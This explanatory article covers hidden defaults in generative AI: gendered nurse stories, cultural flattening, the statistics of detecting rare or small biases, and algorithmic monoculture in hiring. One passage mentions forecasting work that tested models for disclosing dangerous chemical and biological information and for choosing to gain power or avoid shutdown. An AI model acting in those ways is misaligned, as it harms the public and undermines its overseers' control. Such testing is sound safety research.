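# Hidden Defaults in Generative AI: Stereotypes, Cultural Flattening and Effects Visible Only Across Many Users

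## What defaults are and how they can cause harm

Generative AI models produce text, images or computer code in response to a request, called a prompt. Most prompts leave many details unspecified, such as a character's name, a face or the phrasing of a letter. Whatever the model supplies for those details is a default. Researchers study defaults because one model may answer millions of people. A choice that hardly matters in a single answer can reinforce a stereotype, or narrow the range of what people read and see, if the model repeats it across all those answers.

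A request for a short story about a nurse does not specify the nurse's name, sex or age, the country or the hospital, whether there is a partner or a child, or whether the tone is grave or light. Something else has to settle these details before the story can be written. The request is an underspecified prompt, meaning one that many different answers would satisfy, and so is nearly every request for a piece of writing. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024, about 200 times for a very brief, realistic love story centred on a nurse.

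Three other language models then classified each story. On average, they classified the nurse as a woman in 73% of the stories and as a man in 2%, although about 13% of nurses in the United States are men. They classified the couple as a man and a woman in 99%. The nurse's name was almost always Sarah. The 73% figure is imprecise because the three models' individual figures ranged from 60% to 86%. Ambiguous stories counted as a "no", and the models differed over which stories were ambiguous. Their figures for male nurses were nearly the same.

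### One answer is one draw

A language model writes a story about a nurse one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it picks an end marker. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text. For any prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over every text it could return, and the answer the user sees is one draw from that distribution.

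A default is a property of that distribution. Rios-Sialer makes this exact. Pick a feature of interest, such as "the nurse is a man", and give each possible text y a score α(y) between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully present). The default for a prompt x is the average score, with each text weighted by its probability:

default(x) = Σ P(y | x) · α(y), summed over all texts y

Nobody can score every possible text, so in practice people sample answers and average their scores. The 2% above is an average of this kind.

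A reader can therefore learn almost nothing about a model's defaults from one story with a female nurse, since a model that made half its nurses men would still produce such a story half the time. An average can also hide how much the stories differ. A score of 0.5 might come from stories that are all ambiguous or from equal numbers of two opposite kinds, so a claim about how similar the stories are also needs a measure of spread.

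The default also changes with the prompt. When Rios-Sialer started the model's answer with the words "At the altar, the nurse and his partner", the judges read the nurse as a man in 87% of the stories, and same-sex couples appeared in 20%, compared with none under the plain request. In about 12%, the nurse was a woman despite the word "his". Some of those stories introduced a new man as the hero and made the nurse a woman he had met through work.

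The probabilities come from training. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) describes training as a sequence of stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In instruction tuning, it trains on instructions paired with suitable responses, so that it answers a question instead of adding more questions. In preference training, raters compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the kind they prefer more probable. Instruction tuning and preference training together are called post-training. Every stage changes the probabilities, so a default can enter, grow or shrink at any of them.

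### Stereotype, homogenisation and flattening

A stereotype ties a trait or role to a social group and applies it to the group's members without evidence about the individual. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, include neutral and flattering traits as well as insulting ones, and give the "model minority" myth as an example. Under their definition, a statement stereotypes a group when it portrays the members as alike and different from other people, and treats the trait as a sign of really belonging to the group.

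Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of a set of outputs or works, regardless of the quality of each one. It doesn't have to involve a social group. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, found that models asked for a metaphor involving time repeatedly used rivers, which reduces variety without stereotyping anyone. Cultural flattening is homogenisation in which differences between or within cultures disappear or are reduced to a few surface markers.

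Outputs can vary a great deal and still carry a stereotype. A thousand hospital stories could have a thousand different plots, yet make every nurse a woman and every surgeon a man. Changing the overall mix of men and women does not necessarily help. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) tested ten models by having them write openings to stories about people in 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation, with the main character's gender left open. It found more women but the same stereotypes. In a hypothetical example, women could go from 70% to 95% of the nurses and from 5% to 30% of the mechanics, and the gap between the two jobs would still be 65 percentage points.

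Flattening can occur without a stereotype. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026), five models processed 1,490 texts in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. In the paper's example, a message that opens with "Kindly" comes back with "Please". The message keeps most of its meaning but loses a marker of where the writer comes from. "Please" is neither false nor demeaning, and the loss shows only when one compares rewritten messages from Lagos, Delhi and Singapore. Telling the models to keep such markers cut the loss by 29%, so at least part of it was due to a default rather than an inability to preserve them.

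Stereotypes and cultural flattening often occur together in images. Commercial image systems rewrite a user's prompt before generating an image, and Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) studied that step in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*. They submitted 280 everyday scenes such as "a living room", with and without a country, and counted the words that the rewriting added. For the most heavily flattened settings, which were Swiss and Nordic, at least one of the ten most distinctive words appeared in 77–96% of the rewritten prompts. The rewriting added snow, pine and birch to Finnish scenes, even when the subject was advertising or politics, and added pyramids and sphinxes to Egyptian scenes.

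Urman and colleagues treat stereotyping as a kind of flattening, so they count a portrayal as stereotypical only if it is also narrow. This definition fits the added vocabulary they measure, but it fits the thousand hospital stories less well, because one trait is fixed in those stories and everything else varies. This is a reason to treat stereotyping and flattening as separate ideas.

### Unequal decisions and unequal portrayal

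Some defaults harm people by affecting decisions about them. Rios-Sialer sketches a test of medical advice. It takes two sets of patient descriptions, one of Black patients and one of non-Black patients, with the same mix of true diagnoses, and counts how often the model attributes the symptoms to anxiety or offers pain treatment. A gap between the two sets would mean that some patients get worse advice than others with the same illness. Researchers call this allocational harm. In this test, each patient has a diagnosis, so an individual answer can be wrong.

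Representational harm, or harm through portrayal, usually lacks that check. Corvi and colleagues say this harm lies in entrenching a social hierarchy. An output adds to a picture of the world in which some groups have less standing, whether or not anyone loses a job or treatment because of it. In *I Don’t Trust it, but I Use it*, a study of disabled people's use of generative AI, one participant wanted a Christmas graphic of Black women with ornaments. ChatGPT gave her "the same type of black women", which bothered her, though any one of those figures might have been unobjectionable on its own.

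Being left out is even harder to identify, because the output contains nothing a critic can point to. Qadri (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, distinguishes omission, where a culture does not appear at all, from simplification, where it appears in reduced form. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, argue that establishing erasure requires stating what was expected instead. For example, a summary does not erase people's nationalities if the original article never mentioned them. Their definition therefore requires an alternative output, an account of what information the output ought to reflect, and the social or historical pattern that makes the omission a concern.

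The nurse stories are a fair test of this. The judges found no same-sex couples in about 200 of them. No federal survey of the nursing workforce records sexual orientation, so Rios-Sialer extrapolates from a self-selected sample and offers 16% as a deliberately generous upper bound for a realistic share. Even a quarter of that share would mean about eight such stories, so chance doesn't explain the absence. Calling it erasure also assumes that love stories about nurses should bear some relation to who nurses are, a premise that many people will accept but that the data can't establish.

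### When sameness is the right answer

Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that whether variation in a model's outputs is good or bad depends on the purpose. When the aim is factual accuracy, variation is error, since the model should name the same capital of France every time. When the aim is safety, variation means that a refusal or warning sometimes fails to appear. Variation is useful in creative work and brainstorming, and also in representing people and cultures, where the fault is too much sameness.

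A single question can involve several of these aims. In Dhingra's example, someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain needs the same facts about drug interactions and dangerous doses every time, along with a range of treatments to consider.

Jain and colleagues use a finer classification, with eight kinds of task and, for each, the sort of difference between answers that would matter to a user. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one right answer, but "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many, so a model that always answers Mexico is behaving oddly even though it is correct each time. Repeated rolls of an imaginary die should vary. The number of divisors of 196 is always nine, though the method of finding them may change. Requests for a riddle should produce different riddles, not the same one reworded.

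To check whether other people draw the same distinctions, Jain and colleagues had 22 annotators label 105 pairs of answers as the same or different. Half used the taxonomy's definitions and half used their own sense of a meaningful difference. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90. The study is small and left out the mathematical problems, but it suggests that the categories match ordinary intuition.

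The aims can also conflict. Dhingra points to medical work in which leaving out a patient's age or race avoids a stereotype but can make the diagnosis less accurate. The framework reveals such conflicts but does not establish which aim should take priority.

### No neutral default

Declining to choose is also a default. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a paper on AI-written animal stories, cites an earlier finding that leading models from Microsoft and OpenAI often avoided giving the subject of an ambiguous story a gender. A thousand stories with genderless characters make a particular kind of fiction, and a reader who hoped for a heroine does not get one. Asking the user would help in some cases, but a model that asked many questions before every story would be of little use.

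So some default is unavoidable, and people disagree about which one it should be. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six current models 30 times each to create a chief executive in the United States. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women are 33.0% of US chief executives and 49.8% of residents. All six models exceeded both figures, and a developer who wanted to correct them would have to choose which figure to match. No single character is an error, because an invented executive has no true sex.

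Zheng and colleagues argue that anyone who sets such a target must justify what the evaluation is for, whose representation counts, how to divide representation among those people, and which data to use to approximate the result. For ordinary fiction set in a named country, they choose the resident population. They would use the share of current office-holders only if the aim were to mirror the workforce, because that share reflects past barriers and discrimination. Giving every category an equal share has a different weakness, because splitting one religion into two categories would give its members more characters even though the population had not changed.

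They concede that residence is itself a premise a critic could reject. The choice of target strongly affects the scores. For race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, replacing the resident-population target with equal shares moved the individual scores by 0.28 to 0.36 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the outputs were the same.

The same default also suits some users better than others. Urman and colleagues measured how far the meaning of a rewritten image prompt shifted when the user named a country. Naming the United States shifted it least, by 0.21 to 0.31 on a measure where 0 means no change, and naming Finland shifted it by as much as 0.47. Part of that gap may reflect language, since the Finnish prompts were in Finnish. Still, an American who names no country gets a result fairly close to what they would have got by naming the United States. A user in Helsinki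 has to name Finland to get a Finnish setting, and the result then includes stereotypical details such as snow.

Individual users can't easily notice any of this. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) points out that an ordinary user's one-off prompt succeeds if it produces one satisfactory answer. Generating more answers does not always help. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports tests of coding models on programming tasks with incomplete descriptions. In 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the test set, all ten sampled programs behaved the same way, so comparing them would not reveal that the description had more than one reading.

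Defaults are even harder to see in image systems that rewrite the user's prompt before generating an image. Developers can see the rewritten prompt through the programming interface, but the web versions don't show it, and users typically cannot turn the rewriting off. If someone using a web version asks for a living room in Egypt and gets one with a pyramid in the window, they cannot tell whether the pyramid came from the image model or from the rewritten prompt.

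## How many outputs it takes to see a small bias

One user sees very few of a model's answers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that in July 2025, 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, an average of about 26 each. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts weekly users at 1.2 billion by late September 2026. Both user counts somewhat overstate the number of people, since one person can have two accounts.

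Nearly all of these users can miss a problem because it is too rare for most of them to encounter or too slight to show in a few dozen answers. The problem can also be how similar different users' answers are, which users can't see from their own answers alone. Each case requires a different calculation.

### Rare events

Suppose a model gives a demeaning answer to one request in 10,000, at random. (The rate is chosen for the arithmetic; actual rates for stereotypes have to come from audits of real conversations.) The chance that a single request goes well is 0.9999, and the chance that n requests all go well is 0.9999 multiplied by itself n times. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer needs enough requests to bring that product down to 5%. With p as the rate:

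(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, n is about 30,000. A test of 10,000 requests would miss the problem 37% of the time, and a test of 1,000 would miss it 90% of the time.

A user who sends 26 messages a week would take about 22 years to send 30,000, assuming every message is of a kind that could go wrong. But if 1.2 billion users each sent 26 messages a week, about 3 million of them would get a demeaning answer each week. Hardly any of them could tell whether it was a fluke or part of a pattern.

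The same formula works in reverse, where statisticians call it the rule of three. When an event fails to occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, n trials without the event would happen less than 5% of the time. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use this rule instead of assuming that an operation is safe because nobody has been harmed yet. They took the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. Rios-Sialer's nurse stories included no same-sex couples in about 200 stories, so the upper limit is 1.5%. The model may write such a story for that prompt, but only rarely.

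A test that finds no failures overall can still provide only weak evidence about a subgroup. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule works for subgroups such as patients of one age or sex. In that case, n must be the size of the subgroup. If 3,000 varied prompts produce no demeaning answers, the upper limit is 0.1% overall. If only 60 of those prompts mention Nigerians, the limit for Nigerians is 5%.

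The upper limit is also easy to mistake for an estimate of the rate. A test of 1,000 requests that finds no bad answers gives a limit of 0.3%. Multiplying that by the 2.6 billion messages a day that consumer ChatGPT received in June 2025 gives nearly 8 million bad answers a day, although the test is equally consistent with none. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn that such upper limits, adopted out of caution, can backfire when used in further predictions. They recommend starting from what is already known, which for a language model might include the rate in an earlier version.

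### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

The rule of three treats every request as equally likely to go wrong. Real requests differ a great deal, and a few of them may produce most of a rare behaviour. A test that runs each request once and records a pass or a fail can't show this, because a request with a 1% chance of a bad answer will usually pass, just as a request with no chance of one will.

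In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a way to use that missing information. For each query, they estimate an elicitation probability, which is the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. If the behaviour is producing one exact sentence, they can calculate this from the model's token probabilities without sampling. If it is broader, they sample the query a hundred times or more and count how many answers show the behaviour.

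They then look at the top of the range. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability indicates roughly what to expect from the riskiest query in a thousand, and the tenth highest indicates the riskiest in a hundred. What a developer wants to know is how bad the riskiest query in 100,000 will be. To get there, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

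The score rises with p. They plot it against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, and extend the line to the share that matches the larger number of queries. They then convert the score at that point back into a probability, which is the forecast.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.7 at 10,000 and 1.8 at 100,000. The riskiest query in 100,000 would then produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the riskiest query in the test.

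The expectation of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. It shows that the largest values from many kinds of distribution approach one of three patterns. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line here. Jones and colleagues support the choice of Gumbel with an analogy to the way language models improve with more training. The analogy is a reason to try Gumbel but doesn't prove that it applies, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts were.

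Their main experiments tested for disclosure of dangerous chemical and biological information, and a further set used multiple-choice questions in which a model could choose to gain power or avoid being shut down. They did not test any stereotypes. For the main experiments, they generated 100,000 queries per topic, made forecasts from small subsets, and compared these with the larger sets. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases.

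A factor of ten is a generous margin, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 counts as a success if the truth is 1 in 100. Across all combinations of models and sample sizes, 72% of forecasts met that standard. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten did worse, with an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimating is the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

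The highest single probability is not the only thing that matters. The chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

which is the calculation behind the rule of three, with a separate rate for each query. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no individual query is likely to produce the behaviour.

For stereotypes, the method would suit a rare output, such as a slur, better than a common one, such as making the nurse a woman in 73% of stories, which ordinary sampling finds right away. It also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, but users change what they ask. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, while going from 1,000 test queries to one day of ChatGPT traffic is more than a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold that far,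 but their experiments can't confirm it.

### Small shifts

Many defaults are matters of degree. A model might give the main character of an office story a senior job 52% of the time when the character has a man's name and 50% of the time when the character has a woman's name. No single story would be objectionable. Someone who read one story with the name removed and guessed from the job whether it was a man's or a woman's would be right at most 51% of the time.

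With more stories the gap becomes measurable, but slowly. In 100 stories of each kind, chance alone gives the difference between the two percentages a standard error (its typical random variation) of about 7 points, which swamps a true gap of 2. The usual formula for the number of outputs needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests when there is no gap. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real gap, at 80%, so one test in five would still miss it. For rates of 50% and 52%, the formula gives about 9,800 outputs per group, or 19,600 in all.

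| True shares | Outputs needed per group | Extra outputs over a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 90 | 200 million |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 100 million |
| 50% and 52% | 9,800 | 20 million |
| 50% and 51% | 39,200 | 10 million |
| 50% and 50.1% | 3.9 million | 1 million |

The formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of outputs needed to detect the bias but only halves its total effect.

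Chatterji and colleagues count 2,627 million messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025, or a billion about every nine hours. Most of those messages would not call for a character with a job. Writing made up 24% of use by mid-2025, and about two-thirds of writing messages were requests to edit, translate or summarise text the user had supplied. That leaves roughly 210 million requests a day for new text, or a billion in about five days. Many of those requests were for emails with no characters.

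Any claim about a default's total effect needs a count of the requests it could affect, not just the number of users. For the replacement of "Kindly" with "Please" in a Nigerian writer's message, the relevant requests are those to edit existing text, which are about twice as common as requests for new text. For faces in pictures, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that 7.8% of messages from individual accounts involved making, analysing or retrieving media. That figure is only an upper limit, because the published categories are too broad to show how many messages asked for a picture of a person.

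The figure of 9,800 also assumes conditions that real studies often don't meet. A study that compares a model's outputs with a fixed reference, such as a census share of exactly 50%, needs only about 4,900 outputs, because the reference doesn't vary by chance.

More often it is too low. Stories written from the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so 100 stories from each of 98 prompts carry less information about prompts in general than 9,800 stories from 9,800 prompts. If the correlation between stories from the same prompt is only 0.05, the 9,800 stories provide about as much information as 1,650 independent ones. Using the same prompts for both groups and changing only the name recovers part of the lost information.

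Classification errors also raise the number of outputs needed. If the software that labels the jobs is wrong 10% of the time in each direction, a true gap of 2 points shows up as 1.6, and the test needs about 15,300 outputs per group. Some errors don't shrink as the sample grows. In Rios-Sialer's nurse study, a share of 73% would vary by about 6 points either way by chance, but the three judging models disagreed by 26 points over the same stories. Generating ten times as many stories would have reduced the chance variation but left the disagreement much the same.

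### Lost variety

Only a set of answers can be varied, so a single answer can't reveal a lack of variety. When asked for a metaphor for time, a model might offer a river 70% of the time and a thief, a wheel or a candle 10% of the time each. If thirty students in a class each ask it for one, about 21 will hand in essays that use the river. The metaphor may suit every one of those essays, and a student who sees only one essay has no reason to complain, but the teacher who reads all thirty will notice the repetition.

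The chance that any two students get the same metaphor is the sum of the squared shares:

0.7² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.52

This is the collision probability. Its inverse, 1/0.52 or about 1.9, is the effective number of answers. A model that chose equally among k answers would have a collision probability of 1/k and an effective number of k. The class has four metaphors available, but two students match about as often as they would with slightly fewer than two equally likely metaphors. Ecologists use the same sum to measure species diversity, and economists use it to measure market concentration.

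A common alternative definition of the effective number, based on Shannon entropy, gives more weight to uncommon answers and comes to about 2.6 for the same class. Effective numbers from two studies are comparable only if both used the same formula and the same rule for what counts as one answer. For example, a study could count "time is a river" and "time is a stream" as one metaphor or two.

Measuring the loss takes far fewer outputs than finding a two-point shift. A researcher samples answers to one prompt, compares every pair, and reports the share of pairs that match, which estimates the collision probability. A hundred answers make 4,950 pairs, and for the metaphors above the estimate would usually fall within about 0.11 of the true value. Ordinary users miss the loss because they rarely see a hundred answers to the same request. They ask for a recipe, then a letter, then help with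 a spreadsheet, so the answers look varied.

Exact matches are of little use for longer texts. Two love stories almost never agree word for word, so their collision probability would be close to zero even if every nurse were called Sarah. One solution is to pick a feature, such as the name, and calculate its collision probability. Another is to compare whole texts with embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which one can think of as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and its training places texts with similar meanings in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Averaging over all pairs among n texts gives the average pairwise similarity:

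average similarity = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

where eᵢ is the embedding of text i. The collision probability is a special case. If every metaphor had its own direction at right angles to the others, each pair would score 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the average would be the share of matching pairs.

A rise in average similarity shows that texts have moved closer together as measured by one embedding model. It doesn't show what they have come to share, which might be an opinion, a plot, or just a topic or length. Scores can be compared only within one model, because different models spread texts out differently, so a score of 0.6 has no fixed meaning.

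The average can also hide groups within the outputs. A hundred essays that fall into two equal groups, with similarity 0.9 within each group and 0.3 between them, have an average similarity of about 0.6, but so do a hundred essays that are all moderately similar to each other. The 4,950 pairs also come from only a hundred texts, so treating each pair as an independent observation makes the result look far more certain than it is.

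Showing that the model has reduced variety requires comparing the first set of answers with a second set written without it. A high figure on any of these measures is not enough evidence, because the river is an old metaphor and thirty students working without a model might also have used it often.

### Does the bias exist only at scale?

The chance of a rare event and the size of a small shift don't depend on how many people use a model. The first user faces the same 1-in-10,000 chance of a demeaning answer as the billionth, and the first story has the same two-point tilt as later ones. More users produce more outputs to compare and a larger total effect.

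Before release, a developer can generate the 30,000 outputs needed to find the rare event and the 19,600 needed to find the small shift. By comparison, consumer ChatGPT received about 30,000 messages every second in June 2025. The defence that nobody could have known before launch is therefore weak for a two-point gap in a common kind of story, though it is reasonable for an event that happens once in a billion requests, which would take 3 billion trials to find.

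Very large samples create a different problem because they make nearly any gap detectable. With 500 million outputs in each group, a gap of a hundredth of a percentage point would stand out clearly from chance. Over a billion requests, that gap amounts to 100,000 outputs, but a significance test can't show whether that many slightly different stories matter.

The same caution applies to the 20 million figure. Multiplying a gap by the number of requests gives a count of outputs, but estimating harm also requires knowing how each output affects its reader. The twentieth story with a male boss may affect a reader less than the first, or the reader may absorb the idea only through repetition.

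Lost variety comes closer to being an effect visible only across many users. The model's distribution is narrow before anyone uses it, but a single student with a river metaphor loses nothing, because no one else has it. Overlap begins with the second student. The chance that any two students match stays at 52% however large the class becomes, while the number of students with the same river metaphor keeps growing. If employers share a model as these students do, they may share an error, and one applicant can run into it at every firm.

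## What theory says about many people using one model

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If all ten rely on one model that gives each applicant a fixed score, the chance is one in ten. Each employer's error rate is 10% either way, so an audit of any single employer would find no difference.

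Even a small overlap in errors can greatly raise the chance that every employer rejects the same good applicant. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is 1 in 10 billion. If 1% of good applicants have a CV layout that every system misreads, and the remaining errors are independent, each employer's error rate can still be 10%, but the chance of rejection by all ten is about 1%, which is 100 million times higher.

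Researchers use the term monoculture when many people or institutions rely on one model, or on several models that make similar errors. The analogy is to farms that plant a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease.

### Failed by every system

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure how often every system fails the same person. They divide that rate by the rate that independent failures would produce:

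homogenisation = (share of people whom every system fails) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here fᵢ is the failure rate of system i. A score of 1 means shared failures are as common as expected by chance, and a higher score means the systems tend to fail the same people. The formula divides by the rate expected by chance because inaccurate systems often fail the same person by coincidence. Two employers with 10% error rates and a shared model have a score of 0.1/0.01 = 10, while ten such employers have a score of a billion. Scores are therefore comparable only for the same number of systems.

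Bommasani and colleagues expected systems with shared components to score higher. They trained models to predict employment, income and health insurance from US census records, using either the same people's records for all three tasks or separate samples. Sharing the records generally raised the score but barely changed the error rates. Scores were also higher when measured for individuals than for racial groups, so group averages can hide people whom every system fails.

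Sharing a model had less predictable effects. To spot earrings and necklaces in celebrity photos, the researchers either adapted CLIP, a large image model trained on web data, or trained new models on the photos alone. They expected the models built on CLIP to fail on the same photos as one another more often, but the new models did. They suspect that CLIP's broader training kept the adapted models from learning quirks of the celebrity photos.

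*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows that extra models help when each is trained on an independent sample. If a model trained on a random sample misjudges a certain person with probability q, then t models trained this way all misjudge that person with probability qᵗ. But if all the models learn from one sample that happens to include nobody from a small group of qualified people, none of them has any evidence about that group, and all of them may reject its members, no matter how many models are trained.

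### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hires

Monoculture can also harm the employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each have one vacancy and choose from the same candidates. Each candidate has a true value that neither firm can observe. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own recruiters or an algorithm available to both. Both methods make random errors, but the algorithm makes fewer. The two firms' recruiters err independently, while the algorithm gives both firms the same list. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

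Take three candidates worth 200, 100 and 0. In the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Let that factor be 2 for recruiters and 2.2 for the algorithm. Recruiters then put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire works out as follows:

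| | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 124.1 | 122.7 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 128.2 | 123.9 |

A firm gains by switching to the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms switch. Both then end up with 123.9 instead of the 124.1 they had before.

The loss comes from the second hire. When both firms use the algorithm, the average value of the first hire rises from 142.9 to 147.8, but the average value of the second falls from 105.4 to 100. The second firm takes the next name on the same list the first firm used. Its own recruiters would assess the remaining candidates afresh and might find a strong one that the first firm misjudged.

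Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some level of algorithm accuracy always produces this trap if two conditions hold:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list is better on average than the second name on that list.
- The firm that hires second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

The proof starts at the level of accuracy where a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with the algorithm or with recruiters. At that level, if both firms use the algorithm, each does only as well as it would using recruiters against a rival that uses the algorithm. By the second condition, that is worse than each would do if both used recruiters. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate, each firm does strictly better by switching to it, but both still end up worse off than if neither had switched.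 The result resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow every driver down.

The losses in their examples are small. One example with three candidates loses about 4%, and another with three firms and four candidates gives each firm 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under the Plackett–Luce model, another standard model of ranking errors, sharing the algorithm does no harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves that in a related hiring market, firms choosing freely always achieve at least half the best possible total. Such a ratio makes sense only when totals can't be negative. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that if a bad hire can do more harm than good, a shared algorithm can turn a positive total into a negative one.

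### When the number of jobs is fixed

The example of the ten employers leaves out that an employer who wrongly rejects one applicant usually hires another. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) includes this in a model with many applicants and fewer jobs. Each firm sees an applicant's true value plus a random error. Under monoculture, all firms see the same error for a given applicant, while under polyculture, the paper's term for independent evaluation, each firm's error is separate. Firms make offers to everyone who scores above a cutoff, applicants accept the offer they like best, and the cutoff settles at the level that exactly fills the jobs.

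The same number of people therefore end up without a job in both cases, but they are different people. Under polyculture, an applicant needs only one score above the cutoff, so only their highest score matters. If very large errors are rare enough and there are many firms, each applicant's most favorable error is about the same size, so ranking applicants by their highest scores puts them in nearly the right order. Under monoculture, each applicant's outcome depends on a single score, and adding firms does not correct the error in it.

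Applicants who do get jobs are better off under monoculture. Anyone who clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at all of them, so they get their first choice. Sending more applications brings no advantage, which helps people who can send only a few.

The condition about large errors is essential. *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (2024) shows that the advantage of independent evaluation can reverse if wildly generous scores are common enough. The people hired are then mostly those who received such a score, and when there are many firms, hiring comes close to a lottery.

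In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested these predictions by having 20 language models score 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. In one simulation, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were random and independent. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job.

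In another simulation, each firm had one job to fill and each applicant could take only one. As Peng and Garg predicted, applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to be hired, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random. The firms did best when they used the latest models from several companies. Those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy more than made up for this.

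### Which objections survive

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) assesses the main objections to monoculture. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 model of the two firms.

They reject the objection that monoculture shuts more people out of work, arguing that the number of jobs stays the same. They also doubt that monoculture is more likely to shut out a whole social group. If every available algorithm ranks some group last, sharing one algorithm is sure to exclude a group, while using several might not. But if no algorithm ranks a group last, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, while a mixture still could. For example, a candidate whom every firm ranks second can miss every job if each firm has a different favourite.

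They are also unpersuaded by objections about personal control, namely that a shared algorithm keeps rejected applicants from improving and trying again, and that it invites people to game it. They argue that a sensible shared algorithm would respond to new qualifications. Applicants can also game a single firm's algorithm, and a shared one that averages several assessments would be harder to game.

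Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the loss of information. Independent evaluators collectively know more than one evaluator, which is why polyculture does better in both hiring models. But they note that real evaluators often share errors, and that firms can profit by looking for good candidates the common algorithm missed. A shared algorithm could also average many independent assessments. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, this averaging algorithm chose the best hires, followed closely by independent firms and then by an ordinary shared algorithm. Collecting the assessments might cost too much in practice.

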